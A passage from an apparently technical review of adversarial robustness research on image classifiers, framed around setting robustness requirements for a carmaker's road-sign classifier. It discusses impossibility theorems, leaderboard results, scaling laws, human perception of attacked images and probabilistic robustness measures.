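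The theorems also imply little about the off-manifold errors that ordinary pixel attacks mostly find. These errors add nothing to the measure of the error region, yet they may lie very close to every natural crop. Fawzi and colleagues show that a classifier can avoid them in principle by giving each input the label of the nearest image the generator can produce. With this rule, if an attacker who stays on the manifold needs a change of length r to alter the classifier's answer, an attacker who may leave it needs at least r/2.

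Pal and colleagues proved in 2023 that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated in a small volume, meaning that at least one class puts nearly all its probability into a tiny part of the space. "Concentrated" has almost the opposite meaning in the theorems above, where it describes a space in which every sizeable region is close to nearly everything. Data concentrated in a small volume leave most of the space empty, and a classifier can put its boundaries in the empty part. However, a small volume is not sufficient for a robust classifier to exist, because two classes might share it.

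Zhao asks whether high-dimensional geometry explains the adversarial examples found in practice, and answers that it probably does not do so by itself.

### Measuring concentration in image datasets

Anyone with a dataset can test the theorems' main assumption, concentration, by searching for a region that contains, say, 5 per cent of the images and grows as little as possible when enlarged by the attacker's budget. If the best region found grows only slightly, a classifier that erred only there would be nearly as accurate under attack as without an attack, so concentration cannot be what prevents robustness.

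Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, built such regions by covering the densest clusters of images with boxes and taking everything outside the boxes. On CIFAR-10, expanding one region by an L∞ radius of 8/255 increased its share of the test images from 5.94 to 18.13 per cent. To compare more closely with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, they also looked for a region at least as large as that network's clean error of 12.70 per cent. This region grew from 14.22 to 29.21 per cent, while the network's error under attack was 52.96 per cent. The gap was much smaller on handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3, where the expanded region covered 8.28 per cent and the network's error under attack was 10.70 per cent.

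Prescott, Zhang and Evans found much better regions by cutting the space with a single flat boundary (*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, 2021). Their region for CIFAR-10 grew only from 5.22 to 6.28 per cent when expanded by 8/255. To check the method, they ran it on artificial, normally distributed data, where the best possible region grows from 50 to 84.13 per cent, and it found one that grew to 84.18.

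A region in thousands of dimensions can grow so little when, for example, it is defined by average brightness. Suppose the average brightness of sign crops follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a classifier misreads exactly the brightest 5 per cent. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 8/255 can raise a crop's average brightness by at most 0.031. Only the brightest 6.8 per cent of crops are therefore misread or can be made so, however many pixels there are. The bit strings behave differently because their bits are independent, so the share of ones hardly varies from one string to the next.

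Both measurements concern hypothetical error regions, and nobody has trained a classifier whose errors fall in them. Prescott and colleagues say that such a classifier may not be learnable. Both measurements also search for these regions without considering labels. Zhang and Evans, who worked on both, later refined the method to account for labels. They found that real networks err disproportionately on images that people are unsure how to label, and they restricted the search to regions with similarly uncertain labels. This makes their estimates more realistic, since a network is more likely to misread a faint 40 than one that is merely bright.

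Fawzi and colleagues used a generator with 100 latent dimensions, fitted to CIFAR-10. For this generator, their theorem implies that a change of 10 per cent of an image's norm is enough to alter any classifier's label for at least a quarter of images. The usual change of 8/255 is smaller, at about 6 per cent of the norm for an image of medium brightness. For an adversarially trained network, a change of only 0.2 per cent was enough by the same measure. This is a fiftieth of the theoretical limit, so the theorem leaves a great deal of room for improvement.

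### The claimed conflict with accuracy

In the concentration theorems, fewer errors mean more robustness. Tsipras and colleagues argued instead that high accuracy can rule out robustness. In their construction, one strong feature matches the label (+1 or −1) most of the time, say 95 per cent, and each of many weak features correlates very slightly with the label.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the label. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the wrong sign in 0.13 per cent of cases. An accurate classifier will therefore rely on the weak features. An attacker who may shift every feature by 0.06 can give the weak features the distribution they would have under the opposite label, but can hardly affect the strong feature.

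An attacked +1 input then has the same distribution as an unaltered −1 input, except in the strong feature, where any given value is at most 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely. So the classifier labels attacked +1 inputs correctly at most 19 times as often as it mislabels unaltered −1 inputs. A classifier with 1 per cent clean error thus has a robust accuracy of at most 19 per cent.

Stutz and colleagues used their two-feature version to make the main objection, which is that the attack changes the true label. In this example, the attacked weak features typically favour the opposite label by a factor of about 66 million, while the strong feature favours the original by a factor of only 19. The opposite label is therefore nearly always the best possible answer for the altered input, so the accurate classifier is right to change its answer. Mahloujifar and colleagues also note that the result uses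 a different definition of an adversarial example from theirs.

A defender could reply that people decide what a picture shows and may see only the strong feature. The conflict would then be real, but people would be wrong 5 per cent of the time on a task where the network is nearly perfect. Drivers, however, read almost all clear road signs correctly from large, high-contrast shapes, so a classifier that used the same shapes would lose little accuracy.

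Yang and colleagues reported in 2020 that the classes in common image datasets are well separated compared with the usual perturbation radii. If any two natural inputs with different labels are more than 2ε apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust to perturbations of size up to ε. One such classifier copies the label of the nearest natural input. If an altered input x′ is within ε of a natural input x, then the natural input nearest to x′ is also within ε of x′. That input is therefore within 2ε of x and must have the same label, so the classifier is right about every natural input and every permitted alteration. However, this rule needs the complete set of natural inputs. A dataset is only a sample, and the spheres example shows that the rule can do badly with a sample.

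*Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for data with few underlying dimensions. As the number of pixels grows relative to the number of latent dimensions, the most accurate possible classifier loses less accuracy under attack. The paper fitted models with 1, 10 and 100 latent dimensions to handwritten zeros and sixes and computed the most accurate classifier for each model. Fooling these classifiers on an example image took L2 changes of 22.6, 11 and 7 respectively.

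These results remove the claim that accuracy and robustness must always conflict. They do not show that current training methods avoid the conflict.

### Data, model size and computation

A supplier may be unable to train a robust classifier even if one exists. Mahloujifar and colleagues cite two results that seem to disagree about how much data robust learning needs. Schmidt and colleagues showed that it can need more examples than ordinary learning. In their model of two overlapping clouds of points, one example can be enough for good accuracy on clean inputs, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the dimension. Bubeck and colleagues proved that if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples contain enough information to identify it.

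Both can be true, because the "few" in the second result can still be more than ordinary learning requires. Even when a classifier can be identified in principle, finding it may take an impractical amount of computation. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task for which a robust classifier exists and an efficient algorithm can learn an accurate one. No efficient algorithm of a broad, standard type can learn a robust classifier for that task, but nobody has shown that reading road signs is a task of this kind.

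Model size also matters. In 2021 Bubeck and Sellke proved that a model that fits noisy training data and changes its output smoothly needs roughly as many parameters as the number of examples times their dimension. Fitting the data without smoothness takes about one parameter per example. For 100,000 crops, a smooth fit would take about 1.2 billion parameters if all 12,288 values counted as dimensions, but only 5 million if just 50 underlying dimensions mattered. The theorem concerns smoothness on noisy data, so it gives the carmaker a rough guide rather than a minimum size.

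A network can be much too small to meet the strict criterion and still pass any practical accuracy test. For the spheres in 2,000 dimensions, Gilmer and colleagues trained a quadratic network half the size needed for a perfect solution. Its estimated error rate was about one in a billion on the outer sphere and far lower on the inner one.

### What the strict criterion would require of the sign classifier

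The strict criterion also counts errors on unaltered crops, so to meet it, a classifier would have to correctly classify every crop the car might encounter, in any light or weather and from any angle.

The permitted alterations must also never turn two different signs into the same picture. For small pixel changes, the carmaker's limits largely ensure this. The requirement covers only crops whose digits differ from their background by at least 16 levels, so a 40 and a 45 in the same position differ by at least 16 levels somewhere, and changing each picture by 4 levels cannot make them identical. But if a permitted sticker can hide the last digit, a 40 and a 45 can become identical, as they can in fog. The carmaker's rule for crops on which readers cannot agree already excludes such cases.

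The carmaker can look for other collisions by comparing the closest pairs of crops with different labels. If permitted alterations can make even one pair identical, and readers can tell the original crops apart, the carmaker needs to change the limits or exclude one of the crops. Finding no such pair is weaker evidence, because the car will encounter signs that are not in the collection.

Finally, sign crops would have to occupy a small enough volume to leave room for boundaries between the classes, and the supplier would need the data, network and training method to find those boundaries. The first condition is plausible for clear signs, but nothing guarantees the second. On the spheres, ordinary training started from a perfect solution and moved away from it.

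The specification should therefore allow a stated failure rate above zero and define what a supplier must show before attributing a worse result to geometry. The half-space measurement requires little enough computation to run on the carmaker's own crops. If it finds a region that grows from 3 to 4 per cent under the permitted pixel changes, while the supplier's network goes from 3 per cent errors to 40, concentration of measure cannot account for the difference. The supplier then has to look for the cause in its data, its network or its training.

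## How close trained networks come to having no adversarial examples

The impossibility theorems do not rule out classifiers with far fewer adversarial examples than existing networks have. Much of the evidence on engineers' progress toward such classifiers comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its maintainers also invite stronger attacks tailored to particular networks, because they want to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each network.

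*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 network under L∞ changes of up to 8/255 classifies 93.6 per cent of test images correctly when they are clean and 75.28 per cent under attack. For about one image in four, either the network misclassifies the clean image or AutoAttack finds an adversarial example. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues classified about 47 per cent correctly under attack at the same radius.

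In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) set the current record by modifying a network that others had trained. They added an operation that removes small variations of the network's internal values around their averages, which raised robust accuracy from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent. The record still stood in July 2026, and the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Networks that Amini and colleagues modified also lead the other three rankings.

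| Test | Networks | Best robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy of that network (%) | Mean loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 75.28 | 93.6 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 87.28 | 95.51 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 44.78 | 75.13 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 62.12 | 78.80 | 8.5 |

The last column compares all the robust networks in each ranking with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. For about half of them, Bunzel found no published figure for the exact design and so used one for a related design. For the exact matches alone, the mean losses range from 4.0 to 14.0 points. Even these comparisons do not fully isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the published figures come from different training recipes.

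The table does not show how robust a road sign classifier would be. At the same radius, the best robust accuracy is 30 points lower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than on CIFAR-10, which has ten. The sign classifier has 40 classes, which could lower its robust accuracy, but people designed road signs to be easy to tell apart, which could offset this.

### What more data and larger networks could achieve

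More training data seems to make networks more robust, but slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared networks trained on datasets of very different sizes and fitted the success rate of attacks as 55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀(x) per cent, where x is the number of training images. The success rate is about 3 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in data, and would reach zero at nearly 400 quadrillion images if the trend held that far. Networks trained on more data also tended to be larger, so the slope does not measure the effect of data alone. One network did about as well as the others despite training only on ImageNet, which suggests that design and training method matter too.

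Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied network size, dataset size and data quality separately. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. With rare exceptions, they trained each network on each image only once. The images came from seven generator settings, whose quality they measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images. FID ranged from 35.54 for the worst setting to 1.65 for the best.

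They then fitted formulas that predict the loss, a measure that combines performance on clean and attacked images. For a hypothetical generator with an FID of zero, one of these formulas becomes

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but halving them takes about 18 times as many parameters and 20 times as much data. The last term stays the same however large both become. A second fitted line converts loss into accuracy under attack, as 125.75 − 74.96L per cent. A loss of 0.48 corresponds to 89.8 per cent, which is the source of their prediction that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent.

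The exact level is uncertain. Another of their formulas fits the results about as well but has a constant of 0.52, which corresponds to about 87 per cent. The constant for one of the best generators they actually had is 0.55 or 0.56, which corresponds to roughly 84 per cent. These accuracies are also for a weaker attack than AutoAttack, and AutoAttack typically gives figures about one point lower.

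Bartoldson and colleagues used the formulas to choose efficient combinations of network and dataset. Their best network had 366 million parameters and reached 73.71 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time. Amini and colleagues later used it as their starting point. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network would need about 10^30 arithmetic operations of training to match people, even with unlimited perfect data. This would take 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024 about 3,000 years. Their own best network took about 1.4 × 10^21 operations, so the estimate extends the fitted curve by a factor of roughly 700 million.

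The estimate is better evidence that scaling up existing methods is impractical than that robustness necessarily requires this much computation. It assumes one family of networks and one method of adversarial training, and better choices can greatly reduce the computation needed. Using the same amount of computation as the previous record holder, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third as large that was about one point more robust.

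### Attacked images that no longer show their label

A limit near 90 per cent could come from the networks or from the test. RobustBench uses the corrupted-instance definition, so a network must give the original label even if the attack has changed what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues checked how often this happens by examining the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack.

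Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, chose one of the ten classes for each altered image and rated their confidence as low or high. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. Of the images, 1,902 were valid and 727 were not. In 39 per cent of the invalid images, most of the people saw the same wrong class as the network. For example, an attack had made a horse look like a dog. The other invalid images were too unclear to show any class well.

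| | All 10,000 images | The 9,273 without invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, estimated | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The people labelled about 64 per cent of the 2,629 images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that they would have been right about all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, which gives 90.46 per cent overall. That assumption is generous to people. GPT-4 scored 44 per cent on the same 2,629 images, or 85.31 per cent overall under the same assumption.

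The network falls 26.29 points short of a perfect score, with 7.27 points lost on images that no longer showed their labelled class and 19.02 on images that still did. On this evidence, at least 72 per cent of the shortfall is due to the network, including images it would have misclassified without an attack.

The test may account for less than 7.27 points of the network's shortfall. AutoAttack produced invalid images from 727 originals, but other alterations within the same norm ball might have fooled the network while leaving the objects recognisable. If an attacker had to keep the objects recognisable, the network's accuracy would be between 73.71 per cent (if the attacker still succeeded on all 727) and 80.98 per cent (if it failed on all of them). Removing the 727 images from the count, as Bartoldson and colleagues propose, does not show where in this range the accuracy lies.

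Three raters from one research team are also a small and unusual sample, but each was at least 21 per cent less accurate on the altered images than on the originals, so the attack had made the pictures harder to recognise. Using other raters would mainly change which images count as valid. A stricter rule, such as requiring most raters to see the original class, would move some of the 1,902 images into the group attributed to the test.

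The human figure of about 90 per cent closely matches the predicted limit for networks, and Bartoldson and colleagues treat each as support for the other. But the two numbers measure different things, since the human figure describes how well people classify images that an attack designed against one particular network. An attack on a more robust network would produce different images, which might confuse people more often. The match would be more persuasive if it held for several networks of different robustness.

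### Whether people are fooled too

Bartoldson and colleagues did not attack their human raters, and they say the figure of 90.46 per cent does not show how people would perform under attack. Nobody can calculate the gradient of a person's visual system, so experimenters use networks to find alterations and then show the altered images to people.

In an early experiment, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) reported that alterations designed to mislead ordinary networks also misled people who saw the images briefly, but generally not people who had time to look. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that subtle alterations of this kind can influence people's perception too. But an alteration can influence people's choices without making them misidentify the image. For example, people might be slightly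 more likely to pick an altered picture of an elephant as the more cat-like of two pictures, while still recognising the elephant.

Alterations designed against robust networks affect people more strongly than those designed against ordinary networks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used robust networks to find changes to photographs that researchers had assumed were too small to affect people. Some changes disrupted what people saw, and others steered them towards a category that the experimenters had chosen. The effects are probably stronger because a robust network ignores faint patterns, so an attacker has to alter shapes and textures that people also use.

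Researchers also disagree about whether people can predict the labels that networks give to adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that they could for a wide range of images, including some that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks was weak, depended on the images and answer choices, and fell nearly to chance when experiments controlled for such details. If someone must call a yellow pattern either a school bus or a penguin, the colour is enough to suggest an answer. Such guesses show little about whether the person sees a bus, so this dispute has little bearing on how robust people are.

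The results with robust networks matter most for a robustness requirement. They show that people may classify some images in a norm ball differently from the original, even at radii that researchers had considered safe. The network's errors on the 1,902 images whose original class the raters could still see remain errors.

### The images that a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the errors that remain. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class such as "cat" as the set of all possible images that the network gives that label with more than 90 per cent confidence. They hypothesise that these manifolds spread through so much of image space that every image lies close to the manifold of every class. A small change would then be enough to move a picture of a dog into the "cat" manifold.

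To sample a set, they start from an image of random noise and repeatedly change its pixels in the direction that raises the network's confidence in the chosen class. They stop when confidence passes 90 per cent. After collecting many samples, they measure how widely the samples vary. One measure is the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²),

where D is the number of pixel values and each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 10, 1 and 1, it is only 1.4, because one direction dominates. The second measure compares the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. It estimates how many independent ways there are to move within the set, but gives values that are too low when the true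 number is large.

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network's set had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. Salvatore and colleagues compare the 3,060 with about 20 dimensions for natural images, but the 20 comes from the neighbour measure, which gives at least 500 for the network's set. The difference is very large by either measure. It is larger still on ImageNet, where the participation ratio is above 130,000 for an ordinary network and about 20 for natural images. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, gave similar results, even with a meaningless string of letters in place of a description.

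Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, higher robust accuracy correlated with a lower participation ratio. The most robust networks had ratios of about 250. Random noise images were also farther from class sets with lower ratios. Most samples from the networks looked like noise to people, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable. One network with 71.07 per cent robust accuracy produced such images of horses, dogs and deer, and its sets for those classes had participation ratios between 80 and 140.

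These correlations fit the hypothesis but do not establish that wide sets cause adversarial examples. Most robust networks get their robustness from adversarial training, which could both narrow the sets and reduce the number of adversarial examples without the narrowing causing the reduction. None of the networks was trained specifically to narrow its sets. A direct test would narrow the sets by some other method and then measure robust accuracy.

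The confidence threshold is another difficulty. Robust networks are typically only 60 to 70 per cent confident about CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are often at least 95 per cent confident. A threshold of 90 per cent therefore includes most natural images for an ordinary network but excludes many for a robust one. The sets for robust networks may have lower ratios partly because they contain only extreme images. Salvatore and colleagues could have checked this by setting each network's threshold to admit the same share of natural images.

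The comparison with people is also uneven. A person who sees a cat in a photograph still sees one after a faint change to any combination of pixels, so the set of all images that people would call cats extends in every direction. Natural photographs of cats are a tiny part of that set. A perfectly robust network would also need a set that extends in every direction around each photograph, because it has to give the same label throughout the norm ball. Such a network differs from an ordinary one in how far its sets extend and whether they include noise, which the participation ratio reflects only indirectly.

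Salvatore and colleagues support the causal claim with a simplified model in which each set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in the space of images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size.

With D = 3,072, the first part falls from about 509 when d is 20 to 2 when d is 3,060. The full squared distance, which includes the second part, falls from about 500 to about 50 in the simulations. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, whereas an L∞ change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of at most 1.74. So in the model, an attacker limited to such changes usually can't reach even an ellipsoid of full dimension. The model explains why distances shrink as dimension grows, but not why adversarial examples exist within the usual norm ball.

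The study is still useful evidence of how much the leaderboard leaves out. A network can classify 71 per cent of attacked photographs correctly and also be highly confident that some images of noise show a cat. This kind of error matters little to the carmaker if the software that crops signs passes on only signs. It matters more if the software sometimes crops a tree or an advertisement, because the classifier must then choose among 40 signs when the image contains none.

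### Human-like networks and robust networks

If people resist most small alterations, networks that see more like people might resist them too. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested this in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, using 118 networks and 106 benchmarks. Some benchmarks compare a network's internal activity with recordings from primate brains, others compare its answers with people's, and the rest measure performance on tasks such as recognising distorted images.

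A network's average similarity to brain activity explained at most 13 per cent of the differences in robust accuracy. Average similarity to people's behaviour explained about 7 per cent, and only for the smallest of three attack sizes. A few individual benchmarks were much better predictors, particularly ones that involve responses to texture or a preference for shape over texture. But 106 benchmarks and three attack sizes give 318 correlations, so some of the highest may be partly due to chance. Hoak and colleagues also used very small attacks, of up to 1/255, to distinguish between networks whose accuracy stronger attacks would have reduced to nearly zero.

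Robust networks need not be human-like either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared four of the most robust ImageNet networks. For each pair of networks, they used an image generator to find pictures that the two confidently placed in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two classes, with ten judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

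On pictures designed to make two networks disagree, each network matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85 to 87 per cent of the time. The average over all four networks had to be 50 per cent, because the two networks in a pair always disagree and exactly one of them matches any given answer. It is more informative that no network did clearly better than the others. If one of them had categorised images as people do, it would have scored about 86 per cent and the others well below 50.

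The comparison is fairer for seventeen other robust networks that were not used to design the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. Among these networks, Reznik and colleagues found no significant relationship between robust accuracy and agreement with people.

Their pictures lie far outside the norm balls that the networks trained on, so these results are consistent with the networks' RobustBench scores, but they show that those scores imply little about other images. A high leaderboard position is a reason for the carmaker to try a network, but the carmaker still needs to run its own tests. A supplier's claim that its network is "brain-like" or "human-like" is even weaker evidence of robustness than a high leaderboard position.

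### A realistic target for the sign classifier

The carmaker can set its target by measuring what is achievable on its own crops, since it cannot take one from a leaderboard of small photographs. It could train one copy of a network ordinarily and another adversarially, then attack both with the permitted pixel changes. Suppose the ordinary copy has 98.5 per cent clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy, while the adversarially trained copy has 97.8 per cent clean accuracy and 88 per cent robust accuracy. Requiring at least 85 per cent robust accuracy, with a loss of no more than one point of clean accuracy, would then be demanding but possible. If the carmaker required 99.9 per cent robust accuracy instead, a supplier that reported meeting it would probably have tested with a weak attack.

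Repeating the experiment with datasets of several sizes would show whether more data is worth buying. If robust accuracy rises from 84 to 88 per cent when the number of crops grows tenfold, another tenfold increase may add a few more points but will not bring the network near 100 per cent. The carmaker would do better to spend the money on the map and other checks that can catch the remaining errors.

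The carmaker already has human readers check altered crops. When the readers can no longer identify the original sign, the tester should attack the original crop again with half the permitted change, then a quarter, before removing the crop from the count. This catches cases where a strong alteration destroys the sign but a weaker one fools the network and leaves the sign legible. The specification could read: "A crop fails if any permitted alteration makes the network misread a sign that readers can still identify."

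## Choosing between worst-case and probabilistic requirements

So far, a crop fails the carmaker's specification if a single permitted alteration makes the network misread a legible sign. This rule suits stickers, because a vandal needs only one that works. It suits fog less well, because the crop fails whether the network misreads the sign in one patch of fog out of a million or in half of them. For hazards like fog, the carmaker could instead limit how often errors occur.

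### Four ways to measure failure on one crop

Let ℓ(δ) be the network's loss on a crop x with true label y after the alteration δ. Let r be a probability distribution over the perturbation set, and ρ a tolerance such as 1 per cent.

- The worst-case measure is whether any permitted δ gives f(x + δ) ≠ y or, in terms of loss, the maximum of ℓ(δ).
- The error probability is P[f(x + δ) ≠ y] for δ drawn from r. Probabilistic robustness is one minus this number.
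- The quantile is the smallest u for which P[ℓ(δ) > u] ≤ ρ.
- Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average loss over the worst share ρ of alterations. It equals the minimum over α of α + E[max(ℓ(δ) − α, 0)]/ρ, where E is the average over r.

Suppose that 1,000 alterations of a 40 sign are equally likely. Network A reads the sign correctly under 995 of them, with a loss of 0.1, and misreads it under the other five, with a loss of 6, giving the true label a probability of 0.25 per cent. Network B reads the sign correctly under 900, also with a loss of 0.1, and misreads it under the other 100, with a loss of 1.5, giving the true label a probability of 22 per cent.

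| Measure (ρ = 1%) | Network A | Network B | Better network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful alteration? | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Error probability | 0.5% | 10% | A |
| Quantile of the loss | 0.1 | 1.5 | A |
| CVaR of the loss | 3.05 | 1.5 | B |
| Largest loss | 6 | 1.5 | B |

The quantile is unaffected by A's five severe errors because they make up less than 1 per cent of the alterations, while CVaR includes them in its average. A tail measure such as CVaR is therefore useful when some errors are much worse than others. But the training loss reflects the network's confidence, so to measure danger on the road the carmaker would need to replace it with a severity score, such as 1 for reading a 45 speed limit as 40 and 100 for missing a stop sign.

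If no permitted alteration to a single input fools a network, its error probability on that input is also zero, so the worst-case and probabilistic measures never rank two networks in opposite orders there, though they can over many inputs. Wang and colleagues imagine a diagnostic network that is adversarially robust on 80 per cent of medical images but often misreads the rest when the scanner adds random noise. If noise fooled it half the time on those, it would misread 10 per cent of all noisy images. A network that withstood 95 per cent of random alterations overall would misread only 5 per cent, even if an attacker could fool it on every image.

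### Training a network to withstand most alterations

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey, Chamon and colleagues proposed training networks to withstand most alterations of an input instead of all of them. An input counts as a failure only if the probability that a random alteration causes an error exceeds a tolerance ρ. To extend this definition to general losses, they used a quantile of the loss over alterations. Because the quantile is hard to minimise directly, they minimised the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is never smaller than the quantile.

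For each training image, the algorithm draws a set of random alterations and computes the loss on each. It adjusts α until about a fraction ρ of the losses exceed it, then changes the network's parameters to reduce the excess. With ρ = 1, this amounts to training on the average random alteration, and as ρ approaches zero, it approaches training on the worst one.

A robustness requirement is much easier to meet in high dimensions if it tolerates a few errors. A random alteration to a road-sign crop, drawn from an L2 ball of radius ε, spreads its length over 12,288 directions, so its component towards a nearby flat decision boundary is typically only about 0.9 per cent of ε. If the boundary is 2.1 per cent of ε away from the crop, 1 per cent of random alterations cross it. If it is 4.3 per cent of ε away, only about one in a million does. Ruling out every attack in the ball would require the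 boundary to be more than ε away.

Robey and colleagues prove a corresponding result for two normally distributed classes. As the number of dimensions grows, the best linear classifier's probabilistic error approaches the best possible ordinary error for any fixed tolerance above zero, but not for zero tolerance. They also prove that some learning problems need far fewer examples when a small tolerance is allowed, although they construct each problem to suit the tolerance.

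They see these results as evidence that worst-case training is too conservative. The same geometry also shows that such a tolerance gives little protection against an attacker, who can put the entire perturbation into the one direction that matters.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10, with L∞ changes of up to 8/255, show both effects. The network trained with CVaR had 93.82 per cent clean accuracy, and it classified 88.55 per cent of test images correctly under at least 99 of 100 random alterations. The best adversarially trained network scored 82.90 per cent on that measure and had 84.83 per cent clean accuracy. But under a gradient attack, the CVaR network's accuracy fell to 0.71 per cent, slightly below an ordinary network's 1.25 per cent, while the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 50.02 per cent. Lowering ρ raised robust accuracy but reduced clean accuracy.

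### What PRBench found

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, PRBench, compares 229 networks on seven datasets. The 13 training methods include adversarial training, training on random noise and training with CVaR. One hybrid method, AT-PR, searches for the adversarial example with the largest region of errors around it and trains on that. The table gives percentages for one network architecture on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show the average share of random alterations that the networks withstood on images they had classified correctly. The alterations change each colour value by up to 0.03 of its range (about 8 levels) or by up to 0.12.

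| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Noise of 0.03 withstood | Noise of 0.12 withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.0 | 97.64 | 47.07 |
| Random noise | 94.17 | 0.0 | 99.12 | 70.48 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 0.0 | 98.67 | 68.27 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 44.01 | 99.68 | 95.46 |
| Adversarial | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 94.85 |

The ordinary network withstood nearly 98 per cent of the smaller random alterations, but it misclassified every image under AutoAttack. Across the benchmark, adversarial training improved robustness to both random alterations and attacks but reduced clean accuracy. Methods aimed at random alterations preserved more clean accuracy but gave almost no protection against strong attacks. The CVaR network appeared to have 33.45 per cent robust accuracy under projected gradient descent, but this disappeared under stronger attacks.

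Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally provides probabilistic robustness "for free", and they cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. Training times also support their case against CVaR. Robey and colleagues had described CVaR, their method, as requiring considerably less computation than adversarial training, but in PRBench each pass through the training data took 61 seconds with CVaR, compared with 30 for standard adversarial training and 3 for training on random noise.

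However, the conclusion depends on which images one counts. PRBench leaves out images that the network misclassifies without any noise, on the grounds that being consistently wrong is not robustness. Robey and colleagues include them, and their formula already counts a consistently wrong answer as a failure. Among correctly classified images, 98.01 per cent stayed correctly classified under at least 99 per cent of the smaller alterations after adversarial training, compared with 89.82 per cent after ordinary training and 94.9 per cent after noise training. As shares of all test images, the figures are 82.2 per cent for adversarial training, 85.2 per cent for ordinary training and 89.4 per cent for noise training. The best adversarially trained network reached 85.9 per cent.

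Noise training is the best of these methods for small random alterations when all images are counted. For alterations four times as large, adversarial training is better whether we count all images or only those the network classifies correctly before alteration, because it withstands about 95 per cent of alterations, compared with about 70 per cent for noise training. The carmaker should count all crops, because misreading a sign in fog is just as dangerous if the network also misreads it in clear weather.

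### When a successful attack indicates a risk from noise

Engineers often attack a network even when they worry only about accidents, and treat a successful attack as a sign that random disturbances are dangerous too. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) tested this inference. One experiment tried up to 700,000 random alterations of a fixed size on each correctly classified photograph, and counted a failure if any caused an error. Even then, random search found far fewer errors than attacks did, except when the alterations were large.

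To measure how isolated an attack's errors are, Rossolini draws random alterations biased towards the attack. If v is the attack's direction, scaled to length 1, each alteration starts as a sample from a normal distribution with mean κv and variance 1 in every dimension. Rossolini then rescales it to the size of the attack and checks whether the network errs. The alterations are pure noise when κ = 0 and converge on the attack as κ grows.

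Rossolini's reference value for κ is the fourth root of the number of dimensions, about 19 for ImageNet photographs. At that value, the alterations still point about 87 degrees away from an L2 attack, and their effects remain fairly well correlated with those of pure noise. The correlation falls quickly at higher values of κ.

Projected gradient descent, with 20 steps and a limit of 8/255, fooled a standard ImageNet network on almost every photograph. At the reference value, however, only 3.1 per cent of the alterations biased towards those attacks caused errors. The one-step fast gradient sign method succeeded on only 90.9 per cent of photographs, but 14.4 per cent of the alterations biased towards its attacks caused errors at the reference value, so the stronger attack had found narrower pockets of error. Rossolini also designed an attack to find broader pockets by averaging gradients over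 noisy copies of the image. It succeeded on 99.5 per cent of photographs and reached 17.8 per cent at the reference value.

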